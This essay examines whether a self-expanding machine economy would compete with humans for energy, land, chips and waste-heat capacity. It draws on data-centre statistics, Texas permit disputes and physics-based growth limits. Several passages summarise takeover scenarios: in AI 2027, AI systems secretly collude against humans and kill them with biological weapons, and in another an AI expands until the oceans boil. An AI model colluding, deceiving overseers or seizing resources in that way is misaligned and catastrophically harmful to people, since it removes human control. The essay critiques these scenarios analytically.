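The figure of 10¹⁵ is very uncertain. It comes from Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating the figure. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match the brain, given the right software. Estimates based on the brain's known mechanisms ran from about 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, and he put the chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ at less than 10%.

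| Operations per second for one brain | Eight billion on H100-class chips | Eight billion at the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 0.056 TW | 0.23 MW |
| 10¹⁵ | 5.6 TW | 23 MW |
| 10¹⁷ | 560 TW | 2,300 MW |
| 10²¹ | 5.6 million TW | 23 TW |

In the bottom row, even perfect chips would use more energy than humanity does now. But all human brains together run on 0.16 TW, so matching human thought can't require that much energy, whatever the right number of operations is. A machine that needed far more than brains do would be imitating them wastefully. Engineers have not yet learned to build machines as efficient as brains, but if they did, matching all human thought could take very little energy.

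A fixed amount of thinking, then, need not take much energy, but if the amount keeps growing, efficiency only delays the point at which energy use becomes large. If the computing of the 23 MW civilization, already at the Landauer limit, grew 2.5-fold a year, as sales of AI chips have, the civilization would use as much energy as humanity does today after 15 years. Centauri Dreams' *Cloud Computing at Astronomical Scales* (2021) describes a similar result from the astronomers Greg Laughlin and Fred Adams and their colleagues. They estimated that artificial computing could become more than ten million times as efficient, and calculated that if computing kept growing exponentially, in roughly a century it would need all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

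Reversible computers could use less power than the Landauer figure, but they would still need energy for error correction and materials for hardware. Whether a civilization stopped at 23 MW would depend on whether its goals were limited or open-ended.

Efficient computing would also not lower the minimum energy that physical work requires. Separating a tonne of iron from the oxygen in its ore takes at least 7 billion joules, whatever the smelter's design. That much energy would run one of the 10¹⁵-operation brains at the Landauer limit for about 77,000 years.

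### Civilizations that shrink

Some writers expect advanced civilizations to become quiet. They are trying to solve the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens in a galaxy old enough for them to have spread across it.

The futurist John Smart argued in *The Transcension Hypothesis* (2012) that advanced civilizations turn inwards instead of expanding. He thinks technology always moves towards doing more with less space, time, energy and matter, as computer chips have, and he cites the rise in Chaisson's energy rate density as part of the same trend. In his theory, a civilization keeps shrinking its machinery until it lives in something close to a black hole, cut off from the rest of the universe. We would not see such civilizations because they would have lost interest in the space between the stars.

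Lloyd's calculations give this idea some support. In his one-litre laptop, a bit can change about ten billion times while a signal crosses the machine. A computer on another planet would be almost useless to it because of the delay. Compressing the laptop into a black hole would remove most of the delay within the machine, but it would not increase the number of operations per second, and it would cut the memory from about 10³¹ bits to 4 × 10¹⁶. A denser computer must also release its heat through a smaller surface.

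A civilization that lived this way could still use more matter, as long as it was close by. If the machines arose on Earth, the closest matter would be the Earth itself. Smart's theory explains why they might ignore distant stars, but it doesn't imply that they would spare the Earth.

### Civilizations that wait

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković proposed in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that advanced alien civilizations are dormant, waiting for the universe to cool. They called this the aestivation hypothesis, after the dormancy in which some animals pass a hot summer. By Landauer's formula, a joule of energy can erase more bits at a lower temperature. The background radiation that fills space is now at about 3 K, and it will fall to about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K over the next 1.4 trillion years as the universe expands. A civilization that saved its energy until then could erase up to 10³⁰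 times as many bits with it.

The full gain would be very hard to reach. At such temperatures, removing the heat from a single erasure could take about a hundred million billion years. Sandberg and colleagues think a civilization running at 10⁻⁸ K is more realistic, since below that temperature quantum effects replace heat as the main source of errors. By the same formula, its gain would be about 300 million. It could control a supercluster of galaxies and run on 10¹⁰ watts, about one two-thousandth of what humanity uses now. If "advanced" means how much a civilization can compute over its lifetime, this civilization would be a clear counterexample to premise 2.

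Bennett, Hanson and Riedel reply that the civilization would have no reason to wait. The price of kT ln 2 applies when a computer dumps its unwanted bits into surroundings that are already as disordered as they can be at temperature T. The universe today also contains a great deal of matter that is not fully disordered, such as hot bodies near cold ones. An ideal heat engine running between a hot rock and a cold rock can power the erasures and push the disorder into the cold rock, until both reach the same temperature. If the rocks' total entropy starts at S and could rise to S_max, the number of bits they can absorb is

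N = (S_max − S) / (k ln 2).

This formula does not include the temperature of the background radiation, so a civilization could use this capacity now without losing anything. Waiting would help only once the civilization controlled all the matter it could reach and had used up every such difference within that matter.

Bennett and colleagues add that the cooling of the universe gives a civilization another reason to gather matter. It could use even inert material to build insulated containers that trap some of the background radiation. As the walls and contents of these containers came to differ in temperature from other stores, engines could run on the differences. Bennett and colleagues assume nearly perfect engines and insulation, and they admit that a more realistic model of the radiation might undermine both sides of the dispute. On their account, though, a powerful civilization that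 wanted as much computation as possible would be gathering matter long before it went quiet.

Sandberg and colleagues also expect the waiting civilization to gather matter first. Like Bostrom, they assume that nearly all goals benefit from more resources, so the civilization would expand early to secure supplies. It would then leave automatic guards to stop anyone, including its own members, from wasting them. Such a civilization would hold enormous reserves while using very little matter and energy. Its low energy use would not by itself keep it out of conflict with humanity, because matter held in reserve would be as unavailable to others as matter in use.

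The guards might still leave people on Earth alone. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a typical star turns less than a thousandth of its mass into light over its lifetime, and they treat scattered starlight as too thin to be worth saving. A civilization with these priorities would lose almost nothing if people went on living by sunlight. It would have much more reason to stop people from sending self-copying machines to other stars, the paper's example of a ban.

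## Data centres in 2025 and 2026: the overlap that can be measured

Premise 3 is that machines would need some of the same limited things as humans. Data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI and most other online services, already allow a test of this, because households and other industries want the same electricity, land and chips. The test is only partial because people own and maintain data centres and sell what they compute, so whoever loses a resource to a data centre loses it to another person or company, not to a machine civilization.

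### A small share of the world's electricity

The IEA estimated that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours) in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's electricity, as NS Energy reports. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gives 485 TWh for 2025, a rise of 17%. Total electricity demand rose by only 3%, according to the engineering institution IET, so data centres' share grew to about 1.7%. Averaged over the year, 485 TWh is 55 billion watts, or about 0.3% of humanity's 20 TW. This share is smaller because electricity is only part of the energy people use.

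These totals include computing unrelated to AI, such as photo storage and payroll. Electricity use in centres built mainly for AI rose by 50% in 2025. If use in other centres did not fall, the AI-focused centres used at most about 210 of the 485 TWh, because 50% growth to any higher figure would have exceeded the recorded increase for all data centres. The IEA expects AI-focused consumption to triple by 2030 and the total for all data centres to reach 950 TWh, or around 3% of world electricity. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, but the IEA still expects consumption to rise because people are giving AI more tasks, and more demanding ones.

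AI could also change energy use outside data centres. The IEA estimates that if AI makes economies grow faster, world energy demand in 2035 could be 1 to 4% higher than otherwise. It also estimates that proven uses of AI to save energy, such as running factories better, could cut demand by more than 13 EJ a year by then. Data centres are expected to use 950 TWh, or 3.4 EJ, in 2030. The indirect effects could therefore be larger than data centres' own consumption, and they could raise or lower total energy use.

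Data centres use a small share of the world's electricity, but they are concentrated in a few places. According to the IEA, the United States accounted for 45% of their electricity use in 2024, and nearly half of American capacity was in five regional clusters. Data centres used about 4.5% of American electricity that year and over 20% of Virginia's, as Watten, Bistline and Blanford report in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026). In Britain, the IET counts 140 proposed schemes that together could need 50 GW (gigawatts, billions of watts), 5 GW more than the country's present peak demand, though developers will probably not build all of them.

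Location matters because power lines can carry only so much. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, simulated adding 5 GW of data centres at six places on the Texas grid. Without new power stations or lines, the grid would fall about 0.03 TWh short of demand between May and October if the centres were in Houston, and 18.7 TWh short, more than 500 times as much, if they were near the small town of Childress.

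### Household bills

The best evidence that data centres compete with households for electricity comes from PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in 13 American states and Washington, D.C. PJM holds auctions, normally three years ahead, in which power station owners promise to be available when demand peaks. Every successful seller receives the same price, and households pay a share of the cost through their bills. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a study for New Jersey's utility regulator, reports the prices below and estimates from PJM's independent market monitor, which compared each auction with one that left out large new electricity users, mostly data centres.

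| Delivery year | Price per megawatt per day | Rise in total payments due to large new users | Rise in capacity bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | not estimated | not estimated |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | 174% | 1.7% |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | 82% | 0.7% |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | 66% | 1.0% |

A household that draws 3 kilowatts at peak would have paid about $2.60 a month for capacity at the first price and about $24 at the second. A small increase in demand raised prices so much because owners could not build new power stations in time, so buyers bid more for the capacity of existing ones. A price cap of about $325 limited the last two rises. The monitor calculates that without the cap, the large new users would have raised total payments by around 280% in each of those auctions.

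Data centres accounted for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion cost of the latest auction, for 2028/29, the monitor's president, Joseph Bowring, told the trade publication Utility Dive. He puts their share over four auctions at $29.4 billion, or 46%. "This is a cost being imposed on all customers," he told Industrial Info Resources. Much of the cost is for data centres that do not exist yet. In the December 2025 auction, planned data centres accounted for about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion attributed to data centres, Utility Dive reported. The average New Jersey electricity bill rose by 17 to 20% in 2025, though Lahvis and colleagues attribute only part of that rise to the auctions.

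Watten and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for the decade before. They estimate that a 10% increase in a state's data-centre capacity lowered household electricity prices by about 0.4%. At that rate, data-centre growth from 2019 to 2024 would have cut the average household's rates by about 6%. A grid has large fixed costs, such as pylons and substations, and each household's share shrinks when a big new customer helps to pay for them.

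Developers may prefer states where electricity is getting cheaper. To rule this out, Watten and colleagues predicted where data centres would go from the length of each state's roads in the 1947 interstate highway plan, which predates data centres. But road length predicts data centres only weakly, and highways also attract factories and warehouses, which could themselves affect electricity prices. Two of the three researchers work at EPRI, a research institute funded largely by electricity companies. None of this refutes their result, and other cases support it. Alabama Power has asked to cut its customers' rates by $160 million in 2027, mainly because of expected income from data centres, according to *Data Centers Can Lower Your Electric Bill*, by the advocacy group Life:Powered.

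Both findings can be correct. The study by Watten and colleagues ends in 2024, before PJM's high prices reached anyone's bill, and they warn that supply shortages could reverse the effect. A new customer lowers everyone's costs while there is spare capacity but raises them once it runs out. Bills also depend on the rules about who pays. In March 2026, several technology companies promised at the White House to protect consumers from price rises caused by their data centres. Bowring thinks they cannot keep that promise within PJM unless data centres buy their capacity in a separate auction.

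So far, households in PJM's region have paid more for electricity but have not had to do without it. They may face a higher risk of blackouts, because the last two auctions left the region's safety margin 5.6 percentage points below its 20% target.

### Water, land and copper

Figures for water differ greatly depending on what they count. Withdrawal is all the water that a user takes from a river, lake or aquifer. Consumption is the part that does not return, usually because it evaporates. A power station that pumps river water past its condensers and releases it slightly warmer withdraws a great deal and consumes little. Many data centres do the reverse, since they cool their machines by evaporating water. Each litre that evaporates carries away about 2.4 million joules, so a 100 MW centre cooled entirely in this way would consume

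10⁸ W ÷ (2.4 × 10⁶ J per litre) ≈ 42 litres a second,

or 3.6 million litres a day, as much as about 12,000 Americans use at home. Cooling with fans and chillers avoids most of this consumption but takes more electricity, and power stations may consume water to generate it.

In its 2025 report *Energy and AI*, the IEA estimated that the world's data centres consume about 560 billion litres of water a year, including the water used to generate their electricity and make their chips. Farming withdraws roughly 2,800 trillion litres a year and consumes about half of that, so data centres consume around 0.04% as much water as farming. One large centre could still leave a town with a small aquifer short of water, though the same centre would have little effect beside a big river.

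Data centres occupy little land, and supplying their power would not take much by world standards. A solar farm yields about 10 watts per square metre of ground, averaged over day and night, so supplying 55 GW would take about 5,500 square kilometres, or 0.01% of the world's farmland. Some of this land could have two uses. Near Abilene in Texas, cattle graze beneath 421 wind turbines spread over nearly 47,000 acres (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*).

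Housing has been much scarcer than pasture in Abilene, where workers came to build a campus for OpenAI's Stargate project. Average rent rose by nearly 50% in a year, to almost $2,600 a month. Kern reports that a case manager at a local homeless shelter used to find a client a home in a little over a month, and that it can now take up to six months. These clients have gone without homes they need because construction workers and landlords, not AI systems, outbid them. Some of the pressure may be temporary, because building such a campus takes far more people than running it. Estimates of its permanent staff range from about 100 to 1,000.

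Data centres use copper in cables, transformers and cooling equipment. BHP, a mining company that would benefit from higher copper demand, has estimated that they take about half a million tonnes a year. The world uses roughly 27 million tonnes of refined copper a year, so data centres account for just under 2%, close to their share of electricity. Power grids, buildings and electric cars also need copper.

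### The memory shortage

Memory chips are the clearest case of worldwide competition. Phones and laptops need DRAM to hold data in use and flash to store it. AI computers need both, plus high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked DRAM chips placed beside the processor. In February 2026, the market research firm IDC (2026) attributed the memory shortage to AI infrastructure and consumer devices competing for the same production capacity. A factory that makes more memory for AI has less capacity left for phones, wherever the finished chips are used.

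That month, Gartner (2026) forecast that prices of DRAM and solid-state drives would rise by a combined 130% by the end of the year. It expected computers to become 17% more expensive and phones 13%, and sales of both to fall by around a tenth. By late August the outlook for phones had worsened. IDC reported that memory costs had more than quadrupled in a year and forecast a 27% fall in phone shipments for the second half of 2026. It expected the steepest annual decline on record, but it also expected the market's total value to grow by 6.3%, to $613 billion, because the remaining buyers would pay more.

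People with little money lose the most from this. For many people, a cheap phone is their only computer. Phones that cost under $100 might become "permanently uneconomical" to make, an IDC analyst says in *Memory shortage could cause the biggest dip in smartphone shipments*. The same article forecasts a fall of more than 20% in shipments to the Middle East and Africa. These are forecasts rather than final sales, but ICTbusiness' *Memory Costs Will Reduce PC and Smartphone Shipments in 2026* cites a similar one from another firm, Counterpoint, which expected the fewest phone shipments since 2013.

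Factory capacity was scarce, not silicon, which is one of the most common elements in the Earth's crust. Manufacturers can add capacity, although the IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last at least until the end of 2027. Electricity in PJM's region is scarce for a similar reason. Lahvis and colleagues report that developers can open a data centre in two or three years, while a new gas power station may take five or more. If demand triples in five years, as the IEA expects for AI-focused centres, a power company must start building for three times today's demand before it knows whether the customers will come.

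Demand can therefore grow faster than supply even when raw materials are plentiful, and the shortage may end once growth slows. These cases support premise 3 for a period of rapid growth. They are weaker evidence for a permanent overlap, which would require limits that building more factories and power stations could not remove.

### The pause in Texas

About 70% of Americans oppose having a data centre near them, according to a survey that Watten and colleagues cite. Some towns have passed moratoriums, state legislators have proposed bans, and the governor of Texas has intervened.

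On 3 August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centres that wanted to connect to the state's power grid. None could proceed until the state had finished (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). The grid's operator, ERCOT, had already planned to check several of the projects, but the order changed the timetable and added requirements, according to Cobler's later article, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers*. The order also delayed "Batch Zero", a joint study to determine how much electricity each large applicant could receive.

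Abbott extended the order twice in September. National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026) says that on 14 September he told the state's water agency to audit data centres' consumption and enforce its reporting rules. A week later he told the environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data-centre projects until ERCOT had finished. He also wanted developers to pay for all the electrical infrastructure they needed, so that households would pay none of the cost.

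Applications to connect to the Texas grid totalled an estimated 474 GW (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*), more than five times the highest demand the grid has ever met. About 90% of that came from data centres. But Life:Powered cites an estimate that the data centres running in Texas have a capacity of 3.4 GW, with another 4.7 GW under construction. Applying for a connection is much easier than building a data centre, and some developers apply in several places for a single project. The chairman of the state's utility commission said in June that much of the load would never arrive.

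By mid-September, ERCOT had provisionally admitted 362 large projects to Batch Zero, with requests for 191.8 GW, and excluded 373 others, with requests for more than 300 GW, according to KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026). The admitted requests alone were about twice the record demand. Zhou and colleagues modelled a far smaller amount, 38.9 GW by 2030, and found that household electricity in the peak season would cost 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour. That is about a tenth of the 2024 price in the parts of Texas where households choose their supplier, and would add $16 a month to the bill of a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. The increase would be 0.92 cents if developers could build gas power stations beside the data centres.

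The August order applied only to projects that wanted a grid connection, which left a large gap. Kern describes a 2.67 GW gas plant that Chevron plans to build for Microsoft in a thinly populated part of West Texas. The freeze on connections did not affect the plant, because it will supply Microsoft's data centre directly. The September order also covered air permits, which gas plants need. But two campaign groups said that within days the environmental regulator had mailed preliminary approvals for three gas projects meant to supply data centres. Abbott's press secretary replied that no permits had been approved. ERCOT's survey also left out projects that wanted less than 25 MW.

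A data centre with its own power station still competes with other people for equipment. The IEA calculates that developers who rely on on-site gas plants must build 30 to 70% more capacity than the centre needs, to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in demand. By the end of 2025, customers worldwide had ordered 110 GW of gas turbines, while manufacturers could make only 60 to 70 GW, according to an industry estimate that Lahvis and colleagues cite. Leaving the Texas grid therefore shifts some of the competition from Texan households to turbine buyers worldwide.

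The halt on permits lasted less than two months. On 16 November the environmental regulator returned to normal reviews, after learning that ERCOT had finished collecting information on the projects' effects on local communities. The first permit apparently went to SpaceX, for a $24 billion project. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that by 3 December, 95% of the audited projects had answered ERCOT's questions, but only six of more than 400 had agreed to let ERCOT publish their individual answers. ERCOT planned to complete the audit by 10 December and present it to the utility commission a week later. Gina Hinojosa, who won the election to succeed Abbott, has promised her own moratorium when she takes office in January.

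Texans could slow the projects because developers needed permits and grid connections, and voters could replace the officials who granted them. Local governments had less power. Hill County, for example, tried to impose a moratorium but gave up when a developer threatened to sue. People held the money and legal authority that determined who received the electricity.

The machines had no aims of their own in the dispute. A server without electricity does nothing to obtain it, and if customers stopped paying for AI, the owners would have little reason to keep the servers running. Machines that owned their power stations and could repair themselves would not depend on customers, and they might not need anyone's permit. The Texas case therefore cannot test premise 4, which concerns machines strong enough to take what they need.

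## A self-expanding robot economy on Earth

In a self-expanding industry, robots and factories can build more robots and factories without human labour. Its output could grow exponentially, so one that began small might within years take up a large share of the Earth's land or warm the planet with its waste heat. The timing would depend mostly on how long the machines took to copy themselves.

### Doubling times

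Suppose a group of mines, factories, power stations and robots is worth $100 million, and that in a year it makes $80 million of new equipment of the same kinds. If $10 million of that replaces worn-out machines, the group grows at a rate of 70% a year. At a steady rate g, the doubling time is

ln 2 / g = 0.69 / 0.7 ≈ 1 year.

If the owners took half the output for their own use, only $40 million would go back into the group. Growth would fall to 30% a year, and doubling would take 2.3 years.

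Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect such growth to come in three stages. First, AI would direct human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers, and with today's physical technology the robots and their factories could copy themselves about once a year. Eventually, machines built at the scale of molecules might copy themselves in days or weeks, as some living things do. Growth would also speed up because manufacturers learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

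National accounts support the one-year figure. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, starts from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. People now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, partly because extra factories would stand idle without workers. Binder replaces the workers with computers and $30,000 robots, and calculates how fast the economy could grow if all its output went into expansion. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, he allows for poorer ores, costlier energy and construction delays. The doubling time comes to 1.2 years if factories run as intensively as they could in a national emergency, and nine months if they never stop.

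Reaching that pace would take time, because today's economy makes many consumer goods and very few robots. Binder expects the first doubling of electricity generation to take about four years and the second to take two. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* also accounts for cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and other production changes, and reaches doubling times of four to eight months. The economists Trammell and Korinek also conclude that machines that can copy themselves would raise growth greatly.

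One reader of Davidson and Hadshar objected that a solar-powered factory cannot copy itself until it has collected the energy that the copy requires, which takes about a year with today's solar panels. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, Binder describes a power system designed to be copied quickly, with panels made of plastic films a tenth of a millimetre thick that last one year instead of 25. Including batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the system would generate the energy used to build it in about ten days. After accounting for factories and delays, he estimates that it would double in ten days to a month. However, the films use a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale, and Binder thinks robots and computer chips could take longer to copy than power supplies. One year is therefore a more cautious working figure for the whole economy.

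All these estimates assume AI that can do every job needed to run an industrial economy. The person who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder remarked that Binder's analyses show such growth is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. Such growth has not started yet. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 signs of explosive growth and reports no decisive evidence of it.

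### How much heat the Earth can lose

The Earth's temperature is steady when the planet radiates as much power as it absorbs. It absorbs about 70% of the sunlight that reaches it, or 122,000 TW. An object with surface area A and absolute temperature T radiates

P = σAT⁴,

where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. For the Earth to radiate 122,000 TW, T must be 255 K, or −18°C. The ground is warmer, at an average of about 288 K, because greenhouse gases absorb much of its radiation and most of the heat that escapes into space comes from colder air higher up.

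A fusion reactor or a coal fire adds heat that was not part of the absorbed sunlight, so T must rise until the planet radiates the extra power too. Ignoring climate feedbacks, the extra power for a small rise ΔT is about 4PΔT/T, which is 1,900 TW for 1 K. With feedbacks, less extra heat produces the same warming, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas, and melting ice exposes darker ground and sea.

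Climate scientists summarize these effects as the climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change put it at 3 K in 2021, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 K. A doubling traps about 3.9 watts per square metre, so each kelvin of warming takes 1.3 watts per square metre, or about 670 TW of extra heat over the Earth's 510 million square kilometres.

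| Eventual warming | Added heat | Compared with today's 20 TW | Time to reach it, doubling every year | Time to reach it at 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 K | 670 TW | 33 times | 5 years | 175 years |
| 3 K | 2,000 TW | 100 times | 7 years | 230 years |

The likely range of climate sensitivity gives 500 to 800 TW for the first row and 1,500 to 2,400 TW for the second. At the central value, humanity's present 20 TW warms the Earth by about 0.03 K, far less than greenhouse gases do. *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (Hein and Rudelle, 2020) treats the two kinds of warming separately and argues that waste heat alone would limit the size of the world economy even after carbon emissions stopped.

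The oceans heat up slowly, which delays the warming by decades. This delay would be dangerous in an economy that doubled every year. Five years after its heat output reached 670 TW, the output would be 32 times higher, and most of the warming from the original 670 TW would still be to come.

People would also reach their limit for warming well before machines did. A warming of 3 K would damage harvests and make heatwaves deadlier, whereas the owner of a computer that runs at 70°C would mainly have to pay a little more for cooling. Every terawatt of heat that machines release reduces how much everyone else can release before the climate becomes dangerous.

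### Solar power needs land

Solar panels on the ground usually add less heat than fusion for the same power. A fusion plant that turned 40% of its heat into electricity would release 2.5 watts of new heat for each watt it supplied, counting the electricity itself, which also ends up as heat. Most of the sunlight that strikes a panel would have warmed the ground anyway, so the only new heat comes from light that the panel absorbs and the ground would have reflected. The table's figures are for panels that reflect 10% of the light and deliver 20% of it as electricity. They leave out the effect of air and clouds, which stop some reflected light from reaching space.

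| Source of electricity | New heat per watt supplied |
|---|---|
| Fusion | 2.5 W |
| Panels on farmland that reflects 20% of sunlight | 0.5 W |
| Panels on desert that reflects 35% | 1.25 W |
| Panels on snow that reflects 80% | 3.5 W |

Solar power needs land instead of fuel. Binder's thin films would deliver about 40 watts per square metre in a sunny place, averaged over day and night, which is four times what today's solar farms get from their land. If the films covered all land, they would supply about 6,000 TW, or 300 times humanity's present energy use. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* puts the limit for solar power on Earth at about 3,000 times present use. Reaching that limit would mean turning nearly two-thirds of the sunlight that reaches the surface into useful energy, over the oceans as well as the land.

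Growth would use up good land before it overheated the planet. To supply 670 TW, the solar films would have to cover about 17 million square kilometres, slightly more than all the world's cropland. On cropland they would add only half that much heat, so the warming would be about 0.5 K. But nothing would grow beneath them, because films lying on the ground would block all the light. By contrast, cattle can graze beneath wind turbines, as they do near Abilene.

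The machines could start with deserts. The Sahara alone could supply about 370 TW, or 18 times what humanity uses, so an economy that started at humanity's current energy use and doubled every year could grow for four years before it needed farmland. But sending power over long distances would slow growth. In Binder's design with batteries, the energy payback time rises from four days when the power is used on the spot to 28 days when it travels 3,000 kilometres. To grow quickly, the machines would need factories beside the panels, and they could build both in the Sahara. If they expanded from existing factories and ports, the nearest land would often be farmland.

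*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, imagines such an expansion. In one of its two endings, the United States and China race to build superintelligent AI. By 2028 an American system called Agent-5 runs special economic zones, where it directs human workers through their phones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the zones' capacity goes into building more capacity, and by the end of the year they produce a million robots a month. The American and Chinese systems secretly agree to cooperate against the humans, and later a joint successor, Consensus-1, takes over. In 2030 it spends about three months building around people, covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. It then decides that people are too much of an impediment and kills almost all of them with biological weapons.

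Prairies grow much of the world's grain, so the story's overlap with human needs is real. Icecaps are a stranger choice, because they get no sunlight for much of the winter and panels there would add more heat per watt than fusion. In the story, Consensus-1 still has land to use when it kills people. It does so because they are in its way and it is strong enough to kill them at little risk. The scenario shows how an overlap could turn into conflict, but it isn't evidence that it would. Kokotajlo and his co-authors admit that they are guessing at the strategy of systems more capable than any human.

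### Sixty-seven years to boiling point?

A much-discussed estimate of when heat would stop growth comes from Nachtrieb and Smith, who calculate when waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to 373 K, the boiling point of water. They call this the Kelvin limit. If energy use starts at D and grows at a rate r, it reaches the limit after t = k/r years, where

k = ln[(P/D) × ((373/T₀)⁴ − 1)].

P is the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, about 6,000 times D, and T₀ is the Earth's starting temperature. They calculate that k is about 10, which means that energy use would have to grow 22,000-fold, to around 440,000 TW. That would take 1,000 years at 1% annual growth and 67 years at the 15% they estimate for AI.

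The formula is sound, but the 67-year figure again depends on applying AI's growth rate to all 633 EJ of human energy use. Starting from data centres' own demand adds about 40 years, so the surface would boil in 107 years, and only if demand grew by 15% every year until then. The physicist Tom Murphy calculated that boiling would take a little over 400 years if energy use kept growing at its historical rate of about 2.3% a year. According to UC San Diego Today's *Outer Limits Diminishing Resources*, he made the calculation to show that such growth cannot continue, not as a prediction.

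Humans would be in danger long before the surface boiled, as the blog post *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) points out. The post calls 67 years an upper bound for this reason, but that holds only if all energy use grows by 15% a year. It also mistakes the 633 EJ for the demand of data centres alone. If growth of 15% a year started from data centres' own demand, they would produce enough heat to cause an eventual 3 K of warming after about 71 years.

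The starting temperature matters less. A k of 10 requires a T₀ of 255 K, the temperature of an Earth without a greenhouse effect. Using the actual surface temperature of 288 K lowers k to 9.3 and the time to 62 years. Water vapour could matter more. Goldblatt and colleagues calculated in *Low simulated radiation limit for runaway greenhouse climates* (2013) that a hot, humid atmosphere can lose only about 282 watts per square metre, however hot the surface gets. The Earth now loses about 240. An extra 21,000 TW, roughly a thousand times humanity's energy use, might therefore be enough to evaporate the oceans, although the drier parts of a real atmosphere would let more heat out.

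Reaching the Kelvin limit of 440,000 TW would take fusion or another fuel, because the Earth receives only 174,000 TW of sunlight. In Nachtrieb and Smith's simulation, solar panels cover the Earth's surface by about 2100, and fusion supplies the rest until the oceans' deuterium runs out in 2200. By then, demand growing at 15% a year would have reached about 7.5 × 10²² watts. To radiate that much, the Earth's surface would have to be at about 7,000 K, hotter than the surface of the Sun. The simulation evidently puts no heat limit on growth, so its date for running out of deuterium has no practical meaning.

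Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company that would gain if people believed the paper's conclusion that collecting solar energy in space is the "obvious next step". The algebra is easy to check, but the move into space looks urgent largely because of the growth rate Smith chose.

### Boiling oceans and hungry replicators

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine a similar end in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which a superintelligent AI builds factories and power stations until their waste heat boils the oceans. People die as a side effect, because the AI has no reason to keep the planet cool enough for them.

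Physics allows this if the machines have fusion. Ten yearly doublings would take them from 20 TW to about 20,000 TW, the level at which the oceans might start to evaporate, and the deuterium in seawater would last far longer than those ten years. Heating all the seawater from its average of about 4°C to 100°C would take 5.4 × 10²⁶ joules, which is 40 years' output at 440,000 TW even if no heat escaped. Farming would collapse much earlier, so humans would not survive until the oceans boiled.

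The scenario requires the machines to keep expanding on Earth even though each new power station would make all the others harder to cool. Erasing a bit also takes more energy at a higher temperature. A single coordinated AI might stop expanding before these losses outweighed its gains, or build elsewhere. Rival groups would find that harder, because each would get all the output of its own power stations while sharing the heat with everyone.

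Heat would also limit much smaller machines. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (Freitas, 2000) considers microscopic robots that make copies of themselves out of living things until they consume the biosphere. Freitas estimates that breaking down and rebuilding each kilogram of material would take about 100 million joules, most of which would end up as heat. Robots that worked slowly enough to warm the Earth by only about 4°C would need around 20 months to finish. Faster robots would warm it more, so the authorities would notice them sooner.

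Freitas's figures are consistent with the heat limit. All living things together contain about 1.1 trillion tonnes of dry matter. If each kilogram consumed released 100 million joules, consuming all of it in 20 months would release about 2,100 TW, enough to eventually warm the Earth by 3 K. Consuming it in a week would release 180,000 TW, more than the Earth absorbs from the Sun. The heat would give people warning, but they would still need some way to stop the robots. Freitas considers people's readiness to stop them the most important limit.

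### What could stop growth earlier

Particular elements would run short before matter in general did. Binder's solar power system would use up today's known reserves of iodine and caesium at around 100 TW and those of tin near 1,000 TW. Seawater contains more iodine, and other designs could probably do without caesium. Copper is harder to replace, and covering all the land with panels would take 5.3 billion tonnes of it, more than five times known reserves. Miners already work ores that average about 0.5% copper, compared with 2% in 1900. Below about 0.1%, the copper atoms are scattered through ordinary rock, and extracting them takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

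People have mined about 800 million tonnes of copper so far, and nearly all of it is still in use in buildings, cables and machines. Once the good ores were gone, the wiring in human cities would be by far the easiest source of copper. But aluminium, the most abundant metal in the Earth's crust, can carry the same current in a thicker wire that weighs half as much. Mining accounts for only about 1% of an automated economy's output in Binder's calculations, so it could become much more expensive without slowing growth by much. Oil is the exception, because building an economy four times as large would use up most of what remains. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels and nuclear plants at today's costs would lengthen the doubling time from about one year to nearly two.

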